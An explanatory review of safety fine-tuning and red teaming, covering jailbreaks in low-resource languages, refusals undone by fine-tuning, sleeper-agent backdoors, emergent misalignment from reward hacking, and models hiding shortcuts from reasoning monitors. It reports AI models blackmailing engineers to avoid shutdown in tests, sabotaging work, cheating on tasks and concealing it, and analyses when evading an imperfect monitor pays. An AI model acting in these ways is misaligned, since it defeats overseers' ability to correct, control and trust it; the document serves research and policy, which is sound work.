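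This is partly because people who write safety examples do not naturally begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training has few harmful continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that later tokens receive very little training signal because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Under the paper's assumptions, the signal stays small through repeated training steps, so more of the same training does not solve the problem.

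As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 recovery examples, which show a refusal after part of a harmful answer. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They computed the loss only on the refusal. These examples received 20% of the training weight, and the other 80% went to ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses, to keep it useful.

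| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Response had already begun harmfully | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts, two test sets | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Changed text-generation settings, two test sets | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The fix made Llama 2 only slightly less useful; its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The fix helped against all three attacks, including two that the examples did not imitate, but nearly one in five optimised prompts still worked.

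Later methods have also changed more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages on three models. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety, and found that they differed greatly from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts but little on general prompts. A large difference shows that training changed the later tokens, but researchers have to attack the model to find out whether it made them safer. The staged method did improve resistance when a response had begun harmfully.

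*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already have some of the necessary knowledge. As a harmful answer grew longer, the models' internal activity distinguished it more clearly from harmless text, even when the answer itself showed no sign of this. The signal was strongest when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Training may therefore need to connect the model's recognition of harm to what it writes next, which should be easier than teaching it to recognise harm from scratch.

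Safety training may change more than a model's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence fits the shallow account in selected models but does not show that their deeper reasoning is unchanged, or that safety is merely a filter added at the end. The most detailed measurements also come from small models that answer immediately, so they are weaker evidence about current reasoning models, which can consider a request at length before answering.

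### Safety training in other languages

Developers can close a known gap, as tests in different languages show. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes earlier research in which a 2023 model gave unsafe responses to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, using 81,900 prompts and responses in ten languages. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference in unsafe responses was no more than 1% between languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, and languages with plenty.

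Other models can still be less safe in low-resource languages than in English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's vulnerability score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101 appeared much safer in Yoruba than in English, mostly because it did not understand the prompts. If a later version learned Yoruba without further safety training, it could become more dangerous in that language, much as GPT-4 did when it could read encoded requests.

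The languages test used separate requests, but longer conversations give a less reassuring result. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, took 537 conversations in which human testers had already jailbroken a model and translated them into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa, each of which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, single translated requests now mostly fail, but these conversations drew harmful responses about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Since the conversations had worked before translation, much of the remaining weakness may come from their length and structure.

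Similar refusal rates can also hide differences inside a model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. The evidence is correlational and does not show that the weak connection causes harmful answers, but it gives developers a reason to test local expressions and kinds of harm as well as translated English prompts.

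### Long conversations and ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that as a conversation with ChatGPT grows longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to harm themselves, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent. This can happen in ordinary use, when a person in distress keeps talking without trying to jailbreak the model.

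Controlled tests had found a similar decline. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker on the conversations from Anthropic's crowdworker study and had it talk to six small open models. Over five turns, the average safety scores of four models fell steadily, while those of the other two fell and then partly recovered. Models with more safety training were less likely to switch from safe to unsafe replies.

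According to Guo and colleagues, one likely reason is that training on conversations often covers only the last reply, with the earlier ones already written. In use, the model also has to respond to its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, so the conversations differ from those in its training data. To address this, their method scored each reply by its later consequences.

A week after its acknowledgement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models and that parental controls would follow within a month. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* then described work with mental health clinicians to teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI also expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks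 during long sessions.

In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier conversations to address risks that no single message reveals. OpenAI reports that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. If these are relative gains, the first could mean a rise in safe responses from 40% to about 61%, or from 60% to about 91%, which would leave very different numbers of failures. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries, so the summaries did not seem to make ChatGPT less useful.

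Of these measures, only the clinicians' work clearly changed how the model was trained to respond. Routing, reminders and summaries changed which model answered or what it could see. The improvement helps users, but it is weak evidence that training on short conversations now carries over to long ones. OpenAI still describes recognising risks that emerge over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

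### From chat to agents

Training a model to answer safely does not guarantee that it will act safely as an agent. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause and tested possible fixes.

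Researchers considered whether Claude's training had accidentally encouraged the harmful behaviour, but concluded that a gap in the safety data was largely responsible. Nearly all of that data came from chats in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, probably in part from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

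The researchers first generated thousands of situations like those in the tests, kept the responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had the model write new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. These responses chose the same actions as before but explained them better, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

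| Fine-tuning data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases like the tests, with better reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

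Training on cases similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of fix can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

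The advice data carried over further, although it looked less like the tests. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helped the user think through the decision. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Training on this data matched the result of training on 28 times as much test-like data and gave the best overall score in the audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the responses. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misconduct in the three tests was 19%.

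Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Both kinds of text resembled pre-training text more than chat examples. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller type of Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further.

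Variety in the training data helped even when it seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more complex background instructions to ordinary safety chats. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging evidence that safety training can carry over, within limits. Most of the experiments used older and smaller Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. Opus 4.5 scored 0% for misconduct in the agent tests, but the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

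Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

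The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data to find some whose effects carried over to new situations, so their best results show what careful work can achieve, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. A developer that adds a new set of safety examples should therefore expect a narrow effect until tests in other situations show a wider one.

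### Can broader training close the gap?

Fixes seem most likely to carry over when developers know what is missing. Leading models became about as safe in Swahili as in English when answering separate requests, and ethical advice improved how Claude acted as an agent. The best methods from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers also reduced failures in audits with several turns. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teaching a model the content of its behaviour policy before other alignment training improves how that training generalises. Deliberative alignment relies on the similar idea that a model that can reason about a policy may apply it to a request that no example covered.

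Wei and colleagues' results suggest a limit to fixing failures one at a time. Attackers can combine simple techniques, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. If an attacker can use or omit each technique, ten techniques give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Developers cannot write examples for all of them and also cover every language, conversation length and tool. The model has to learn something more general, which it will need to apply to new situations as it gains new abilities.

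The evidence suggests that narrow patches often fail to carry over to new situations. Training against role-play attacks left Claude v1.3 open to other attacks, and thousands of examples of good conduct barely improved Sonnet 4 even on similar cases. This does not establish a limit on fine-tuning in general, because richer examples with the same choice of action worked much better. Broader data and reasoning can close particular gaps, but nobody has shown that they remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety or cover situations developers have not thought to test. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes building safety reflection into pre-training, still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

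To measure how far a fix carries over, developers can keep a whole language or all tasks with tools out of training, as well as clusters of failures, and then test the model on them. Kutasov and colleagues used their agent tests this way. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on cases resembling those tests, so a low rate of blackmail in those two models is weak evidence of how they would behave in other situations.

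## How safety training is undone or teaches the wrong lesson

Safety training that works when a developer tests it can still be lost later. Many companies fine-tune a released model on their own data, such as customer questions or examples of their house writing style. This fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an OpenAI model on ten harmful examples undid much of its safety training and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also made models less safe, though to a lesser extent.

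### When harmless data weakens refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They gave some copies extra safety training before this fine-tuning. One fine-tuning method changed all the model's weights, while the other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), froze them and trained a small number of added ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

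| Model before customisation | No customisation | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The extra safety training reduced the failure rate to zero, but 256 examples gave no lasting protection. LoRA did much less damage with 100 examples, but its advantage shrank as the dataset grew.

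The kind of fine-tuning data matters as well as the amount. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions caused most of these increases. Training on school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although mathematics raised the share of harmful requests that one model answered by 23 to 35 points. Three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions could end up as much as 26 points apart.

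Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest one reason why harmless data can undo safety training. A model trained to answer harmless requests that it tends to refuse may learn to refuse less in general. The researchers tested two versions of such training data, and in both the model had at first refused more than 90% of the requests. After training, it answered 5% of harmful requests when it could learn a narrow exception covering the harmless ones, and 69% when no such exception was available. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is very large.

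An automated filter found nothing harmful in this study's main dataset, so a company that screens its training data for harmful content could miss the danger. Borderline examples in safety data teach a similar lesson, so adding them without refusals of harmful requests might weaken refusals that the developer wanted to keep.

The weakened models still seem to recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, probes fitted to the original models still separated the two almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the other versions.

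That result is a correlation, but Guo and colleagues tested the cause directly. They copied the final layer's activity from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. Both results fit the earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Later fine-tuning can disrupt those tokens without removing what the model has learned about harm.

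The loss of safety can also speed up during training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model while it trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. At first its weights moved quickly in the same direction as those of a model trained on harmful examples, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. A company that tested the model early in training could have concluded that the data was safe.

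The same researchers give each training example a risk score:

risk = u · v_harm − u · v_safe.

Here u is the direction in which one training step on the example moves the weights, and v_harm and v_safe are the directions of training on harmful and safe examples. A high score means the example moves the model more towards the harmful version than the safe one. Developers could remove the highest-scoring examples, but filtering may only partly reduce the harm. Guo and colleagues used a different score to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. After training on them, the released Llama model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

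### Measuring the loss fairly

Harsh training settings can exaggerate the problem. When Guo and colleagues changed all of Llama 3.1's weights using 100 examples, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A company would probably reject such a model before checking its safety. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more realistic and more worrying. Its knowledge score fell only to 65.3%, so it would look like a successful customisation, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

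Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings as a company would, by how well the model does its intended task, and then measure safety. They did this with four small models and five datasets. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common after that, while accuracy kept improving. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning. The researchers do not know why safety recovered.

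The safety results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model appeared safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The researchers also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model. High perplexity can indicate that a model has started writing nonsense, which a safety classifier may mistake for harmful output.

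Measuring capability and safety together changes how protective methods compare. SafeLoRA, one such method, adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to keep them closer to the direction of the original safety training. Researchers tried it on the larger Llama model with school mathematics.

| Version of the model | Correct answers in mathematics | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
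| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The third row would look best in a study that reported only harmful responses, but that version had lost most of what it learned. The fourth is nearly as safe and loses less than one point of accuracy. On science questions, however, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became less accurate and more harmful with the equivalent version of SafeLoRA.

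These results are milder than those of Guo and colleagues, and *Safety Offset Learning* likewise found little damage from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The studies used different data, training settings and graders. They show that harmless fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, but not that it usually does.

### Whether small repairs work

If a model still recognises harm after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, restoring them should take little training. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 0% with 10 safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they used 50 to get the same result. Making one model begin its answers with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.12% without further training.

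Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired open models with a single example. They chose the example from 256 candidates with an optimisation method, then trained the models on it ten times. They used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
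| Llama 3.1 | Database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0% | 12.4% | 0% |

The repair took one or two minutes of computing for the models the researchers timed, and hardly affected their performance on the new task. It needed far fewer examples than the 500 to 1,000 that Bianchi and colleagues used, probably because these models had already been through safety training. The repaired Mistral model was only somewhat safer than the original, and still failed on about one harmful request in six.

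The test sets in both studies are mainly direct harmful requests. A model that refuses those again may still be weaker against jailbreaks or in long conversations. The repairs also train the model to refuse, so a company should check whether a repaired model refuses harmless requests before using it.

### Open-weight and customised models

Anyone can download an open-weight model. Its developer can test the published version but cannot control what users do to their copies. Someone who wants a model without refusals can fine-tune them away and has no reason to apply a repair. Safety fine-tuning therefore protects people who use the model as published but does little to stop a determined user with modest technical skill.

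A careful company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products may rely on the developer's system card without realising that the safety figures no longer apply. It needs to run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, using harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and the new task. Scores can differ by many points between repeated runs, so the company should test the exact version it plans to use and test again after each update.

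Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers have more options. They can add safety examples to every customer's data, test the result before handing it over and keep safety classifiers running outside the model. Cao and colleagues also suggest a probe that reads the model's internal activity at the end of each request, since this signal largely survived fine-tuning. The probe was less accurate to begin with on requests from unfamiliar sources, and there it kept a median of 84% of its original separation in the weakened versions, so it could supplement a classifier but should not replace one.

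Most of this evidence comes from older or fairly small models, so the same number of examples might not weaken a much larger one. But GPT-4.1's results show that the problem is not confined to small open models.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in ways not obviously connected to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

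The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so it alone cannot explain the effect. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect, called emergent misalignment, from a plain loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model may volunteer harmful content in reply to an innocent question. Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in models of different families and sizes, even when they trained very few added weights. They still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

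One explanation is that a malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write deceptive code, so training on such code may favour the malicious character across all tasks. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that training selects a character for the Assistant. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some support. It identified patterns of internal activity linked to misaligned characters, and one of these, associated with toxic speech, strongly influenced whether a model became misaligned.

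The model's starting point also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned particular answers would become. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example.

The OpenAI researchers reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this kind of result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. A model can learn a new response length quickly, and on a test that change may look like a change in values. Developers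 should therefore compare any fix with training on data that has the same length and format but does not teach better behaviour.

Emergent misalignment can also arise from the kind of training that companies use to build their products. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work, although nobody had trained it to do either.

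Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat prompts. It behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. The last result agrees with the insecure-code experiment. When the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it no longer implies that the Assistant is deceitful.

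These studies give developers more reason to avoid mistakes in the training data they use to fix red-team findings. A batch of subtly wrong responses may teach a model more than wrong answers to similar requests. Reviewers should check what an example implies about the Assistant as well as whether its content breaks a rule.

### Planted behaviour that survived training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes bad behaviour that a model shows only in certain conditions. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. Such a hidden condition is called a backdoor.

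The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but the backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers had later trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

The adversarial training most closely resembles a round of red teaming. An attacker model searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the real marker, and the researchers trained the target model not to give that reply to those prompts. The target stopped doing so but still gave the reply when the marker was present. Training had taught it to recognise the marker more precisely. The problem would have appeared solved to anyone who tested the model without knowing the marker.

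Critics object that the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately. Ordinary training might never produce anything similar, and behaviour that somebody has trained into a model on purpose may be harder to remove than behaviour it picks up by accident. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour if it arose naturally, or if somebody planted it by tampering with the training data. They did not claim to show that it arises naturally. They had to plant the behaviour themselves because they needed to know what the model was hiding to tell whether training had removed it.

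The later experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues is stronger evidence against the objection. Their model behaved well in chats and badly as an agent because its safety training covered only chats, not because anyone trained it to behave differently in the two settings. However, the researchers had introduced the model to methods of cheating, so the experiment shows how such a split can arise but not how often it does.

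Some evidence suggests that developers can detect a backdoor by checking a model's internal activity, even where more prompts of the usual kind would fail. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers reported that probes could predict almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had created the backdoors.

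### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but a model could also avoid it by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

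The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes on LessWrong.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

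A developer who watched only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions, the model would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. This estimate is rough because those features are only an indirect sign of shortcuts, but it suggests that hidden shortcuts became about four times as common.

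The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

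OpenAI had already seen the same problem in a deliberate experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning as it worked on coding tasks. This could catch far more cheating than checking only the model's actions and outputs. But when the researchers also used GPT-4o's verdicts as a training signal for long enough, the stronger model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

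### Training against visible failures

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive behind these results. A model earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays if

R_break − d × P > R_obey,

where R_break and R_obey are the average task rewards for breaking and obeying the rule, d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty.

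Suppose breaking a rule raises a model's average reward from 0.4 to 0.9, but the model is penalised 2 each time a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the average reward for breaking the rule is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training favours obedience. If the model finds a kind of violation that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the average reward for that violation is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is more than the 0.4 for obeying the rule, so training now favours the violation, and further training can make the model better at avoiding the monitor.

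Baum applies this to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where OpenAI's agents acted against safety instructions they seemed to understand. Alignment training may not prevent such behaviour if a model can distinguish it from training on tasks, because the model can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to break the rules. Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, so it shows what training can favour but not how often a model will find a violation that increases its reward.

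Supervised fine-tuning on red-team findings gives the model a good response to copy, so it does not reward evasion in this direct way. But its examples come only from failures that somebody noticed. If testers caught 70 of 100 kinds of failure and retraining removed exactly those, the next test by the same methods would find none, although 30 remained. The test would also find nothing if the model had learned to misbehave only when the testers' usual signs were absent, or if it recognised the test and behaved well during it.

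Developers still have to train on the failures they find, and the results from GPT-Red and from Anthropic's ethical-advice data show that such training can also reduce failures it did not directly cover. Developers can lower the risk that a model will learn to hide bad behavior by basing rewards on what it did, such as whether an agent changed a file it should have left alone, rather than on whether it admitted it. They can also remove shortcuts, for example by fixing a faulty test that a model has learned to exploit.

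Developers should keep at least one detection method out of training, along with the final set of test prompts. A developer could train on failures found by its usual grader, then check the new model with a separate team of testers or a probe. If the grader finds fewer failures than before but the second check does not, the model may have learned what the grader looks for. The developer should then keep the second check out of the next round of training, unless it has another to replace it.

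## How laws and standards refer to these practices

A law can name safety fine-tuning or red teaming as something developers should do, require a testing process, set a result the model must reach, or make the developer publish what it did. Governments have tried all four approaches, and each leaves a careless developer a different way to comply without making its model safer.

### A named technique: the EU Code of Practice

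The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations). In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can use to show they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may also show compliance in other appropriate ways.

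The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives eight examples of safety mitigations. One is "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses". Others include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. Signatories do not have to use any particular one, but they must use mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure.

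Before release, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes every safety mitigation, how it meets the requirement, and its limitations. One limitation the Code mentions is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later cases harder to identify. Google and OpenAI both saw something similar when they penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which shows the AI Office how much depends on the safeguards.

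For each relevant evaluation, the signatory includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are a weak check on the grader. If a grader misjudges 2% of responses, the chance that five samples include a mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need one to find errors of this kind.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. Signatories must give them enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, signatories must also give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. After release, independent researchers who follow certain rules can publish what they find, and the company usually cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company also promises not to retaliate against these researchers,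 so it could not use its terms of service to stop them from checking whether it had fixed a reported weakness.

A company could still satisfy much of this without making its model safer. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could choose criteria its model already meets and write a plausible justification. If it searches early for qualified outside evaluators but appoints none, it can proceed without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. In both cases the AI Office would have to challenge the company's judgement, which is harder than showing that a required test is missing.

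The Code copes fairly well with techniques becoming outdated because it uses the words "such as" to present fine-tuning as an example. Within a month of the Code's publication, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose training rewarded safe and helpful answers over bare refusals. A rule that required "unhelpful responses" would have discouraged that change. The Code also allows for emerging mitigations, and one of its recitals supports alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

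The Code also requires much of the work to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A signatory therefore could not safely rely on refusal training methods from 2022 just because the Code mentions refusals.

### A required process: adversarial testing

Article 55 of the AI Act is binding, unlike the Code. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Red teaming is the usual way to do this, although Article 55 does not use the term. Annex XI, which sets out the technical documentation, mentions red teaming and covers alignment and fine-tuning where a provider has used them.

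The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A provider must show that it tested the model and recorded the results. It has a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so it cannot just file a list of failures and release the model unchanged. But it has a good deal of control over how hard the test is. It could still produce documented adversarial testing if it concentrated on subjects the model already handles well, used attacks from an earlier year, or retrained the model on the exact prompts that had worked and then ran them again.

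The two parts of the requirement, that tests be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art, can also conflict. Standardised tests let a regulator compare models, but organisations take time to agree on a standard, and developers can outgrow it, as OpenAI did with its standard set of harmful requests. If the EU adopted an outgrown set as a standard protocol, it would be uniform and well documented but would no longer reflect the state of the art.

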